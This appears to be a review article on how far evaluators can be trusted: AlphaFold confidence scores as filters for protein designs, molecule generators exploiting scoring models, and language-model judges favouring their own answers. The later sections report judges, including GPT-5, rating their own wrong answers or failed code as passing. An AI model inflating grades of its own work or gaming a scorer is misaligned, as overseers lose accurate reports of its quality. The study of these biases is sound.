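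A score that only moderately separates designs that work from those that fail is still useful for choosing which to make. Keeping the half of the designs with the highest pLDDT raised the success rate from 39% to 57%. The discarded half must have had a success rate of about 21%, so the filter also removed a little over a quarter of the designs that worked.

Confidence was less useful for comparing different kinds of protein. Failed designs with easily predicted shapes often scored higher than successful designs with hard-to-predict shapes, so no single threshold worked for every kind of protein. Most failed designs (65%) were insoluble or clumped together, problems the predictors were never trained on. Korbeld and colleagues found that neither AlphaFold2 nor ESMFold could distinguish natural proteins that dissolve when a laboratory produces them from those that don't.

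The strongest evidence for these scores comes from binders, proteins designed to attach to a chosen target. Kovalevskiy and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which developed AlphaFold, describe a study that used AlphaFold to filter designs from an energy-based method. The filter kept designs with a low average predicted aligned error (PAE) between binder and target, which is AlphaFold's estimate of the error in their relative positions. This raised the laboratory success rate 8- to 30-fold.

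### Predictions that lean on natural relatives

AlphaFold2 normally receives an alignment, a table of related natural sequences, along with the sequence whose structure it has to predict. Korbeld and colleagues tested whether the alignment keeps AlphaFold2 from detecting bad designs. They randomly replaced between 10% and 60% of the amino acids in each of 50 natural proteins, making 64 versions at each level. More than a handful of random changes usually ruins a protein.

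When 30% of the amino acids were replaced, AlphaFold2 with alignments still passed more than 60% of the sequences at a pLDDT threshold of 70, and about 30% at a threshold of 85. Without alignments, it passed almost none once 20% of the amino acids had been replaced. Korbeld and colleagues also calculated physical energies for the heavily mutated sequences that had passed, with results suggesting that most would not fold. A bad design can therefore get a high score because it resembles natural proteins that do fold.

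The same problem appeared in 493 designs with laboratory results. Alignments made AlphaFold2 much worse at predicting success for two sets of barrel-shaped proteins, but made little difference for designs with few or no natural relatives. Garcia and colleagues had found ESMFold better than AlphaFold2, but Korbeld and colleagues found that AlphaFold2 usually did better once they removed the alignments.

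Removing the alignments creates a different bias, against natural proteins. Without them, AlphaFold2 passed only about 40% of the shortest natural sequences and almost none longer than 150 amino acids, even though all of them fold. Sequences from ProteinMPNN, the most widely used model for choosing amino acids, passed far more often on the same backbones. Part of that difference may be real, because evolution rarely selects for maximum stability and designed proteins are often very stable. But AlphaFold2 also tolerated more damage to ProteinMPNN's sequences. With 10% of the amino acids replaced at random, nearly 60% of ProteinMPNN's sequences passed, compared with about 10% of natural ones.

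Proteins made of helices also passed more often than other kinds, so a generator that produces mostly helices has an advantage on this test. That advantage is partly deserved, because helical designs also tend to succeed more often in the laboratory.

### Generators rewarded with the predictor's confidence

Some methods use the structure predictor both to create a design and to check it. In one such method, called hallucination, a program starts from a random sequence and keeps changing it until the predictor gives a definite shape with high confidence. In *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN*, Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues (2022) tried to produce 150 proteins that researchers had designed this way with AlphaFold. Most were insoluble, and the median yield of soluble protein was 9 milligrams per litre of bacterial culture.

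They then kept some of the backbones and had ProteinMPNN choose new sequences for them. Of 96 redesigned proteins, 73 were soluble, with a median yield of 247 milligrams per litre, and 50 formed the intended single unit or cluster. The comparison isn't exact, because the second batch used only some of the backbones, but it suggests that many of the backbones were workable and that optimising for AlphaFold's confidence had produced poor sequences for them.

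Recent binder generators still use closely related scores for design and evaluation. *Scaling Atomistic Protein Binder Design with Generative Pretraining and Test-Time Compute* (2026) introduces Proteína-Complexa, which generates many partial designs and continues those that score best. For protein targets, the score is AlphaFold2-Multimer's PAE between binder and target. A finished design counts as a success if, according to AlphaFold2-Multimer, the same PAE is below 7, pLDDT is above 90 and RMSD is below 1.5 ångströms.

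This is metric interference, and it may affect the comparison with rival methods. One rival, BoltzDesign, optimises its designs for a different predictor, Boltz-1, so an AlphaFold-based test may underrate them for reasons unrelated to binding. The paper justifies the test by citing evidence that these scores correlate with laboratory success. But a correlation measured on ordinary designs may not hold for designs that a search has optimised for a high score.

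Other results in the paper suggest that the interference doesn't explain everything. In one comparison, searching with PAE as the reward raised the average number of distinct successes from 77.0 to 83.4. Using a physical energy as the reward, the strength of hydrogen bonds between binder and target, raised it almost as much, to 82.4. The program calculates that energy from a predicted structure, however, so the reward isn't fully independent of predictors. Without search, Proteína-Complexa also beat other generators, with 14.4 distinct successes per target against 4.7 for RFDiffusion when ProteinMPNN chose the sequences for both. But its training data included AlphaFold structures that its developers had filtered by confidence.

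### A second model trained on the other half of the data

Drug designers have the same problem with small molecules. They often train a classifier to predict whether a molecule is active against a disease-related protein, then have a generator search for molecules with high scores. In 2019, Renz and colleagues devised a control to test whether such scores are reliable. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, describe and reproduce the control but dispute what its results mean.

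Renz and colleagues split a set of tested molecules into two random halves with the same proportion of active ones. They trained three random forests, whose score is the share of decision trees that predict activity:

- The optimisation model learned from the first half, and its score guided the generator.
- The model control learned from the same half with a different random seed.
- The data control learned from the second half.

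The generator had no access to the two control scores. They serve the same purpose as the held-out predictor in the speech study, but here the models differ only in their seed or their sample of the data. If the generator finds molecules that really are active, all three scores should rise together.

Across three datasets and three generators, the optimisation score climbed while the control scores levelled off much lower, and in some runs fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting quirks of a particular model and a particular sample of data. They suggested stopping the search when the control scores stop rising. Langevin and colleagues point out that training the control takes a large part of the data, which leaves less for the optimisation model and makes it weaker.

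### Was the gap there before the generator started?

Langevin and colleagues argue that the control lacked a baseline, because nobody had checked whether the three models gave ordinary molecules similar scores. So they set aside 10% of each dataset before training, added close chemical variants to get smoother estimates, and compared the models' scores on these molecules, none of which came from a generator.

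For the molecules that the optimisation model scored highest, its scores already differed from the data control's by about 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, in all three datasets. In the dataset for a protein called EGFR, the molecules with the highest optimisation scores, 0.5 to 0.6, had data-control scores below 0.2. This is not very surprising given how little data there was. The EGFR set had 842 molecules, only 40 of them active, so each half had about 18 active examples after the 10% was set aside.

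Langevin and colleagues then used these ordinary molecules to work out what control scores to expect at each optimisation score. The generated molecules' control scores didn't fall below the expected range. The existing disagreement was therefore enough to explain the gap, without assuming that the generators had exploited the model's flaws.

They also built two tasks on which the models agreed from the start. For one, they paired similar molecules and split each pair between the two halves. For the other, they kept one of the original datasets but changed the random forests' settings to make the forests less sensitive to individual molecules. The large gap between optimisation and control scores disappeared on both tasks.

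In the second experiment, Langevin and colleagues also started the generators from different molecules, so the models' agreement may not be the only reason the gap disappeared. Pairing similar molecules also gives the two models nearly the same training data, so the data control may share the optimisation model's errors and fail to reveal them. They acknowledge that their results don't prove that generators never exploit a model's biases.

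Researchers disagree more about what causes the gap than about whether it exists. Choosing molecules by one model's score tends to inflate the scores of the molecules chosen, whether a generator selects them or a chemist picks them from a list. The remedy depends on the cause. If the generator causes the gap, stopping it earlier should help, but if the scoring models cause it, designers need better data or more stable models.

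A gap also doesn't measure the inflation exactly, because the data control can be wrong too. If all the known active molecules of one chemical family are in the first half, the data control may underrate a new molecule of that family that works. The models can also agree on a score that is too high. Even on tasks where the control scores kept up, one generator produced molecules that no chemist would want as drugs, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds.

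Later work has kept both explanations. *Automated patent extraction powers generative modeling in focused chemical spaces* (2023) uses two terms from Kajino and colleagues. "Reusing bias" comes from training and evaluating a generator with information from the same data, and "misspecification bias" comes from a predictor being unreliable far from its training data. *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* addresses misspecification bias. In *Diverse Hits in De Novo Molecule Design* (2024), Renz, Luukkonen and Klambauer repeated that generators tend to conform too closely to an imperfect scoring function. *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design*, a 2025 review, still lists exploitation of scoring biases among the main difficulties of the approach.

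## Language models grading their own answers

When a language model grades its own answers, the evaluator and the system under test are the same network, unlike in drug design, where the scoring model and the generator were separate. The answers therefore resemble what the evaluator learned, even if no one has tuned them to score well. Many models used as judges rate their own answers higher than people or other judges would. Researchers disagree about the cause and about how much of the effect remains after accounting for the answers' real quality.

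### How a judge gives its verdict

A judge can either give a single answer a grade, such as 7 out of 10 (direct scoring), or pick the better of two answers to the same question (pairwise comparison). Most research on self-preference uses pairs because people choose between two texts more consistently than they grade single ones, which gives researchers a steadier standard to compare the judge with. But *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that found bias in direct scoring too, with judges favouring models from their own family when grading against a rubric.

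Judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position. Researchers deal with this by asking the judge twice, with the order of the answers swapped. If they have access to the model's probabilities, they average each answer's probability over the two orders instead of recording only which answer won. For example, a judge that gives its own answer a probability of 0.8 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second gives it an average of 0.7. Without the probabilities, researchers usually treat a verdict that changes with the order as a tie, or leave it out.

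### Recognising one's own text

Zheng and colleagues described the bias in 2023, in the paper that introduced MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two widely used tests of chatbots. They called it self-enhancement bias and listed it alongside judges' preferences for longer answers and for answers in certain positions. The same paper supplied a main argument for using language models as judges, which was that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. The rates were 80% to 85% and 81% to 82% of comparisons, according to the figures quoted by Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. Self-preference could still account for some of the comparisons on which GPT-4 and people disagreed.

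Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that a model favours its own text because it recognises the text as its own. They showed models pairs of news article summaries, asking in one prompt which summary the model had written and in a separate prompt which was better. Models that were better at identifying their own summaries also showed a stronger preference for them.

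Self-recognition and self-preference could be correlated because some other ability drives both. To test this, the researchers also fine-tuned models to change how well they recognized their own text, and self-preference changed with it. Swapping the labels that named each summary's source reversed the preference for some models and datasets. But as Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri point out in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), the study didn't compare the models' preferences with people's, so the models may have preferred their own summaries because those summaries were better.

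### GPT-4's verdicts beside people's

Wataoka and colleagues made that comparison with 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena. Each contains two models' answers to a user's question and a person's verdict on which was better. Eight of the models that had written the answers also served as judges. For each judge, the study took the rate at which it agreed with people who had preferred its own answer, and subtracted the rate at which it agreed with people who had preferred the other one. A judge that is equally accurate in both cases scores zero. GPT-4 had the highest score, based on these counts:

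| | GPT-4 chose its own answer | GPT-4 chose the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| People preferred GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 |
| People preferred the other answer | 160 | 118 |

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time in the first row and 42.5% in the second, so its bias was 0.52. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, two small open chatbots, also showed clear self-preference, while three other models slightly underrated their own answers.

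Grading its own answers raised GPT-4's win rate by only 2.3 points, much less than one might expect from 0.52. GPT-4 chose its own answer in 2,012 of the 2,238 comparisons (89.9%), and people chose it in 1,960 (87.6%). The difference is small because people seldom preferred the other answer, and because GPT-4 sometimes chose the other answer when people preferred its own. Part of the 0.52 may also have a cause other than self-preference. If GPT-4's answers were usually better, the cases where someone preferred the other answer were probably close calls, and any judge would disagree with people more often on such cases.

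### The familiarity account

Wataoka and colleagues suggest that judges favour familiar text, and that their own text just happens to be familiar. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is how surprising a particular language model finds a text. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities:

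perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens of a text. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. It would also be 4 if every token were one of four equally likely options. If each token had a probability of 1/2, the perplexity would be 2, and the text would be more predictable to the model. Models generate text by choosing tokens to which they assign high probability, and every model in the study had a lower average perplexity on its own answers than on other models' answers.

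Wataoka and colleagues calculated the difference in perplexity between the answers in each pair, grouped pairs with similar differences, and compared how often the judge and people chose the first answer in each group. Of the six open models they could test this way, nearly all chose low-perplexity answers more often, and four did so more strongly than people. The researchers then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that didn't. At a given difference in perplexity, four of the six judges chose the first answer about as often whether or not the pair included their own answer.

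This is fairly good evidence that familiarity matters, but it may not be the whole explanation. One of the four judges that relied on perplexity more than people did, an early open assistant called oasst-pythia-12b, was also one of the three that underrated their own answers, even though its own text was familiar to it. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexity values for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference. They added several Llama models from Meta, which also relied on perplexity more than people did, but the dataset had no human verdicts on those models' own answers.

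Researchers who read examples of GPT-4's self-preference mostly found differences of style, not factual errors. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began by explaining that it couldn't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. People and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer with the disclaimer.

### Changing two words, then all of them

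If judges favour text they recognise, disguising it should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, using multiple-choice questions about long stories and magazine articles. Each model picked an option and wrote a short reason. A judge then compared its own response with another model's. Mahbub and Feng analysed only pairs in which exactly one of the two chosen options was correct.

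The most important cases are those where the judge answered wrongly and the other model answered correctly. In these cases, judges tended to prefer the responses they identified as their own, with a correlation of 0.63. DeepSeek-V3, the strongest of the five main judges, estimated its own win rate at 73%, compared with 66% according to the answer key, while the weaker judges underrated themselves.

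Mahbub and Feng then had a separate model replace two words of the judge's response with synonyms. Judges identified their own responses less often after this, and chose their own wrong answers less often too. The new words hadn't simply made the responses worse. Thirty hired annotators found no difference in quality over 500 examples, and judges reacted to the change much less when the response was another model's. Four additional judges gave these results:

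| Judge | Identified its own response, before and after | Rejected its own wrong answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.3%, 7.1% | 26.8%, 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 67.0%, 65.9% | 28.8%, 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.2%, 72.9% | 28.3%, 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2%, 42.8% | 60.6%, 63.9% |

The connection with recognition looks weak here, since Mistral Small hardly ever identified its own response yet improved the most. The synonyms may have worked by making the text less familiar, which would fit the perplexity account better than the recognition one.

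The gains were also modest, and three of the four judges in the table still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. A judge that favors its own responses less because of the disguise can also reject correct ones. Across all pairs with one correct answer, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.

A more thorough disguise had the opposite effect. Mahbub and Feng asked each judge to paraphrase the other model's response, so that both responses would sound like the judge. Judges then identified their own responses more often than before and chose their own wrong answers more often. They suggest that a judge with no stylistic clues relies on content and prefers the option it believes to be correct, which is the one it picked when answering the question.

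This result is hard to explain by style alone. It is weaker evidence against the familiarity account, because perplexity depends on content as well as wording. If a model's own answer is C, an argument for B may have high perplexity for it even in its own phrasing. But the experiment didn't measure perplexity, so this is only a possibility.

Style still mattered. In another test, Mahbub and Feng paired the judge's wrong option with a reason written by the other model, and the other model's correct option with a reason written by the judge. This made the three larger judges more likely to choose the correct option and the two smaller judges less likely to. For the larger judges, then, familiar wording could outweigh their earlier belief.

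### When the judge's answer really is better

A strong judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, which is not bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates this justified preference from bias by using tasks whose answers a program can check: mathematics problems, general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark, and short programming exercises. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven models.

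Models that were better at solving problems preferred their own answers more often, but they also judged more accurately. The correlation between solving and judging ability was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for general knowledge and 0.90 for programming. On mathematics pairs with exactly one correct answer, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the time when it chose its own answer, so by this measure nearly all of its self-preference was justified.

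When only the other model was correct, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer in 86% of cases on mathematics and 73% on general knowledge. Stronger models generally did this more often than weaker ones. A strong model can still be right in most of the cases where it chooses its own answer, because its answer is seldom the wrong one. Suppose a judge and another model answer 100 questions that only one of them gets right, and the judge is right on 95. If the judge chooses its own answer on all 95 and on four of the other five, it is right in 95 of the 99 cases where it chose itself.

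The 86% doesn't by itself show favouritism, because a model that has misunderstood a problem is likely to misjudge solutions to it too. It might accept a wrong answer it didn't write just as easily.

### Gold judgments for open-ended answers

Most of what judges grade has no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "gold judgments", the combined votes of three models that were not under test (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). Its DBG score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate those answers get in the gold judgments.

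In one comparison with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5-72B underrated its own answers. It gave them a win rate of 52.3%, while the gold judges gave them 54.5%, so its DBG score was −2.2 points. Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%, so the two models' ratings alone would suggest mild self-preference by at least one of them.

The gold judges are themselves learned evaluators. On 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models, they gave the larger model a win rate of 66%, close to the 63% people gave it. But they agreed with people on only 74 of the individual pairs, so the method is better suited to averages than to single verdicts.

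A simple model helps to interpret the score. Let δ be the quality gap between the judge's answer and the other one, and let b be the judge's bias towards itself. The chance that the judge picks its own answer is σ(δ + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would pick it with probability σ(δ), so:

DBG = average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)

If b is 1 and the two answers are equally good, the bias raises the rate at which the judge picks its own answer from 50% to 73%. If its own answer is much better, with δ at 3, the same bias raises the rate only from 95% to 98%. DBG scores are therefore comparable only between judges that faced similar quality gaps.

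Chen, Wang and colleagues found that larger models are less biased. They paired Qwen models of different sizes with Llama 3.1 70B. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, had a DBG score of 41.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. But a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones will split its votes about evenly. If the gold judges give that judge's own answers a win rate of 8%, random voting alone produces a DBG score of 42.

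They also tested the effect of style by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same new style. The DBG score of a base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and the other models tested improved too. Two differences between the experiments could explain why this seems to contradict Mahbub and Feng's paraphrasing result. The rewriting left neither answer in the judge's own words. Also, two replies to an open-ended request needn't disagree about a fact, so the judge has less opportunity to rely on its own beliefs.

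### Votes for another model's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated favouritism from poor judgment more directly in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took the cases where a judge's answer had lost to a better one and measured how much of the vote the judge gave its own answer. Then they replaced the judge's answer with one from a third model that had also lost to the same opponent, and asked the judge to vote again. The question was just as difficult for the judge, but neither answer was its own. They measured self-preference as the difference between the two votes.

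The study reran four earlier experiments this way, including those of Panickssery and colleagues, Mahbub and Feng, and both Chen teams, with 16 judges and 37,448 pairs. These are results for general-knowledge questions from MMLU, with the middle column calculated from the other two:

| Judge | Vote for its own wrong answer | Vote for another model's wrong answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
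| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.9% | 51.1% | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.8% | 42.5% | +10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 60.0% | 47.1% | +12.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 67.6% | 50.5% | +17.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.8% | 39.5% | +7.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |

Most of the votes that each judge gave to its own wrong answers would also have gone to another model's wrong answers. The excess, which is the judge's added preference for its own wrong answers, grows with model size in both families. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B still had an excess of 20.0 points, though this is based on only 20 wrong answers, while none of the four Llama models had an excess.

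On open-ended requests, the half-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 49.8% of its vote to its own inferior answers and 50.0% to other models' inferior answers, so its DBG score of 41.7 came from guessing rather than favouritism. The 14-billion-parameter model, which had looked almost unbiased, gave its own inferior answers 9.2 percentage points more of its vote than it gave other models' inferior answers.

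A judge can have a low DBG score despite an excess like this because opposite errors cancel. In Roytburg and colleagues' terms, a judge's overall bias is the credit it gives its own losing answers minus the credit it withholds from its own winning ones.

### What the 51% and the 89.6% measure

The paper's abstract reports that 51% of the examples in earlier findings stayed statistically significant against the new baseline. An "example" here seems to be a combination of judge and task, not a single verdict. In the main results, 28 of the 54 combinations (about 52%) have a p-value below 0.05.

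The body of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* gives 89.6% as the average share of measured self-preference that disappears when the baseline is subtracted, leaving 10.4%. The data support this meaning, since averaging the reductions for the 50 combinations outside the summarisation tests gives almost exactly that number. The abstract, however, describes the significant half of the examples as "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", as if they contained most of the bias. The lay summary gives 89.6% as the share of reported instances that lack true self-preference.

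Judges in those 50 combinations gave their own losing answers an average of 38.8% of the vote, 4.8 points more than they gave other models' losing answers. The results varied widely. Some judges gave their own losing answers less of the vote than other models', so their measured self-preference fell by more than 100%. Llama 3.2 3B's fell by 167% on general knowledge. On open-ended requests, Gemma 2 9B kept more than half of its measured self-preference, 22.9 points out of 43.5.

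The baseline depends on the third model's answer being about as bad as the judge's own. Roytburg and colleagues matched the answers only on both having lost, but they found similar results when they required both to contain the same wrong answer. That check is important given Mahbub and Feng's finding about belief, because if both answers make the same mistake, the judge's belief in that mistake can't explain why it prefers one of them.

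The matching is least convincing for the news summaries on which Panickssery and colleagues based the recognition account. GPT-4 gave its own losing summaries about 18 to 23 points less of the vote than it gave other models' losing summaries. Those came from later models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and may well have been better. So the rerun casts doubt on the original finding for GPT-4, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 was biased against itself.

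Asking the judge to reason before voting, a common remedy, also looked less effective when measured against the baseline. Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often after writing out their reasoning, and that models trained to reason at length did so least often. In the rerun, reasoning helped some judges, but Qwen2.5-14B's excess on mathematics rose from none to 18.4 points, perhaps because its reasoning led it back to its own mistake.

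### Twenty models compared on equally good answers

Yang, Hu and colleagues tested whether more capable models are fairer judges of their own work. Their 20 models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored every model's answers to 100 open-ended requests on a scale of 0 to 10, and answers within a quarter of a point of each other counted as equally good. Three human experts sorted some of the hardest cases, and their judgments agreed with the score-based results on 79.8% of pairs.

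Each judge then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The study measured how often the judge chose its own answer both times, then subtracted the rate at which the same judge chose a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the strongest self-preference of the 20 models, choosing its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the weakest, choosing its own answer in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models favoured their own answers by a statistically significant margin, nine favoured other models' answers, and three did neither.

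More capable models weren't consistently less biased towards their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues found no clear relation between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference. When one answer was much better than the other, 13 of the 20 judges identified it at least 80% of the time. Of those 13, six favoured themselves, four favoured others and three were close to neutral. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a self-preference of 22.6 points, while an earlier DeepSeek-V3 had 2.4.

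The baseline corrects for less than the paper suggests. It is meant to remove a judge's general preference for a certain length or style. But it is calculated from pairs of other models' answers, with each answer in turn as the designated one, so a judge whose verdict never changes with the order scores 50% whatever its preferences. Subtracting the baseline therefore corrects only for inconsistency. If a judge favours bullet points and also writes them, that preference still counts as self-preference. GPT-5 and Gemini also determine which answers count as "equally good", so a judge with different standards could appear to favour or disfavour its own answers.

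Yang, Hu and colleagues had four of the models with high self-preference choose between two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, and by 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat. Asking a judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

### How much self-preference remains

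Small, weak judges show very little self-preference once researchers control for answer quality and for the judge's own mistakes. They overrate their own bad answers, but they also overrate other models' bad answers. The clearest remaining cases are larger models, especially Qwen2.5 at 14 billion parameters or more and Llama 3.3 70B on general knowledge, with an excess of roughly 13 to 23 points. Size doesn't reliably predict self-preference, since Gemma 2 9B had an excess just as large on open-ended requests and the Llama models had none on mathematics.

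An excess of 20 percentage points applies only to comparisons that the judge should lose. If those are a fifth of the total, the excess adds about four points to the judge's win rate, enough to reverse a close overall result.

A weak judge's score for itself can be far more inflated even without self-preference, because its random votes raise the win rate of any poor model, including itself, towards 50%. The distinction between self-preference and guessing matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Replacing the judge with another model of the same ability would remove self-preference but leave the guessing, which only a more accurate judge can fix.

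None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. Capable judges have differed even in the direction of their bias, so developers can't tell from a new model's size or benchmark scores whether it grades its own answers fairly. They would have to test it on answers whose quality they can establish independently.

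## Health and instruction-following benchmarks graded by checklist

Many benchmarks now use rubric grading instead of asking a judge to pick the better answer or assign a mark. The judge gets a list of criteria for each prompt and decides yes or no on each one, and a program adds up the results. A criterion might be that a reply contains no commas, or that it tells a user with chest pain to call an ambulance.

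Self-preference is still possible when a judge grades by checklist, because the judge may be grading its own text and many criteria call for an opinion, such as whether a vague warning counts as advice to seek urgent care. But there were good reasons to expect less of it with this format. The judge sees one reply at a time, so the order of two replies can't sway it, and it doesn't have to decide what separates a 6 from a 7. Narrow questions also leave less room for the judge to favor a certain style or length.

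### From verdicts to a score

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics to grade medical conversations. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create the benchmark's 5,000 scenarios. AI companies still use it, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes results for HealthBench and a newer version, HealthBench Professional.

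Each criterion carries points, which are positive for something the reply should do and negative for an error or a danger. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation of part of the benchmark, give the scoring rule:

conversation score = total points of the criteria met / total of all the positive points

A model's overall score is the average over all conversations, limited to between 0 and 1. Suppose a reply tells a user with chest pain to call an ambulance, but adds that driving to hospital alone is fine. With made-up criteria and points, a correct judge and a lenient one might mark it like this:

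| Criterion | Points | Correct verdict | Lenient verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | +9 | Met | Met |
| Explains why chest pain can be an emergency | +5 | Met | Met |
| Asks about other symptoms | +6 | Not met | Met |
| Suggests driving to hospital alone | −8 | Met | Not met |
| Score | | 6/20 = 0.30 | 20/20 = 1.00 |

Wrongly passing the question about symptoms adds 0.30 to the score, and overlooking the driving advice adds 0.40. If a judge made both mistakes in one conversation out of 15, and no others, the model's average would rise by about 4.7 points on a 100-point scale.

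### Criteria that a program can check

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) began with criteria that a program can check. They used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with 834 instructions, such as "no commas". Twelve models wrote replies and judged all the replies, including their own: three Gemma 3 models, two Llama 4 models, three Qwen 3 models, GPT-5, GPT-oss-120B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

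The measure uses only criteria that a reply failed according to the program:

self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A judge that wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. Dividing the two rates corrects for general leniency, so a judge that passes 60% of everyone's failures has a ratio of 1. Models from the judge's own family don't count as unrelated and have a separate ratio.

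| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.6% | 95.8% | 1.03 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.1% | 70.6% | 1.12 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 80.0% | 61.7% | 1.30 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 24.1% | 18.5% | 1.30 |
| GPT-5 | 21.9% | 14.9% | 1.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.9% | 36.6% | 0.98 |

Eleven of the 12 judges had ratios above 1 for their own replies, and all 12 did for replies from related models. GPT-5 had the largest ratio, but it is also one of the least certain, with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 2.53. GPT-5 failed only 32 criteria and passed itself on seven of them, when its treatment of other models would predict about five. The result for Qwen 3 235B is more certain (1.11 to 1.48) because it failed 65 criteria and passed itself on 52 of them.

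GPT-5 looks more clearly biased on a measure that compares whole replies. When a reply should have lost to another model's, GPT-5 scored it as a tie or a win 1.66 times as often if the reply was its own as if it came from an unrelated model (interval 1.10 to 2.35). Nearly all of the errors in its own favor turned a loss into a tie.

The ratio is a poor measure of how far a score moves. GPT-5's two or so extra passes add about a quarter of a point to its IFEval score, while Qwen 3 235B's 12 extra passes add about 1.4 points. The ratio also has a ceiling for lenient judges. Gemma 3 4B passes almost every failed response, so its ratio couldn't exceed 1.04 even if it passed all of its own.

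Pombal and colleagues found a much larger effect on LiveCodeBench, where the criteria are tests that a piece of code should pass. As judge, GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of the 337 tests its own code had failed (38%), but only 1.9% of those that unrelated models' code had failed, a ratio of about 20. Part of that gap arises because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot. On tests that both GPT-5 and one similarly capable model had failed, the ratio was between 5 and 12, depending on the other model. Some of the remaining gap may come from GPT-5 misunderstanding the problem, as in the earlier mathematics tests, rather than from favouritism. The 128 mistaken passes add only about two points to GPT-5's score, because its code legitimately passed 94% of the tests.

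More reasoning didn't reduce the bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only judge in the IFEval test with a ratio below 1 for its own replies, had a ratio of 1.56 at low reasoning effort and 1.63 at high. Its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its remaining lenient errors were more concentrated on its own replies.

Rubric grading produced much less self-preference than pairwise comparison when Pombal and colleagues tried both with the nine open models. It produced no less self-preference than a single mark for the whole reply, but the judge had to give that mark as a fraction of the listed criteria, such as "2/3", so this was still checklist grading with only the final step changed. The experiment doesn't show how rubric grading compares with a free overall mark out of 10.

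### Five judges voting

Pombal and colleagues then took a majority vote of five judges, one from each family. On IFEval, this lowered GPT-5's ratio from 1.47 to 1.10 and Qwen 3 235B's from 1.30 to 1.19. It hardly changed the ratios for Gemma 3 27B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none of the five changes was statistically significant. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's ratio fell from about 20 to 4.2, a large improvement but still far from neutral.

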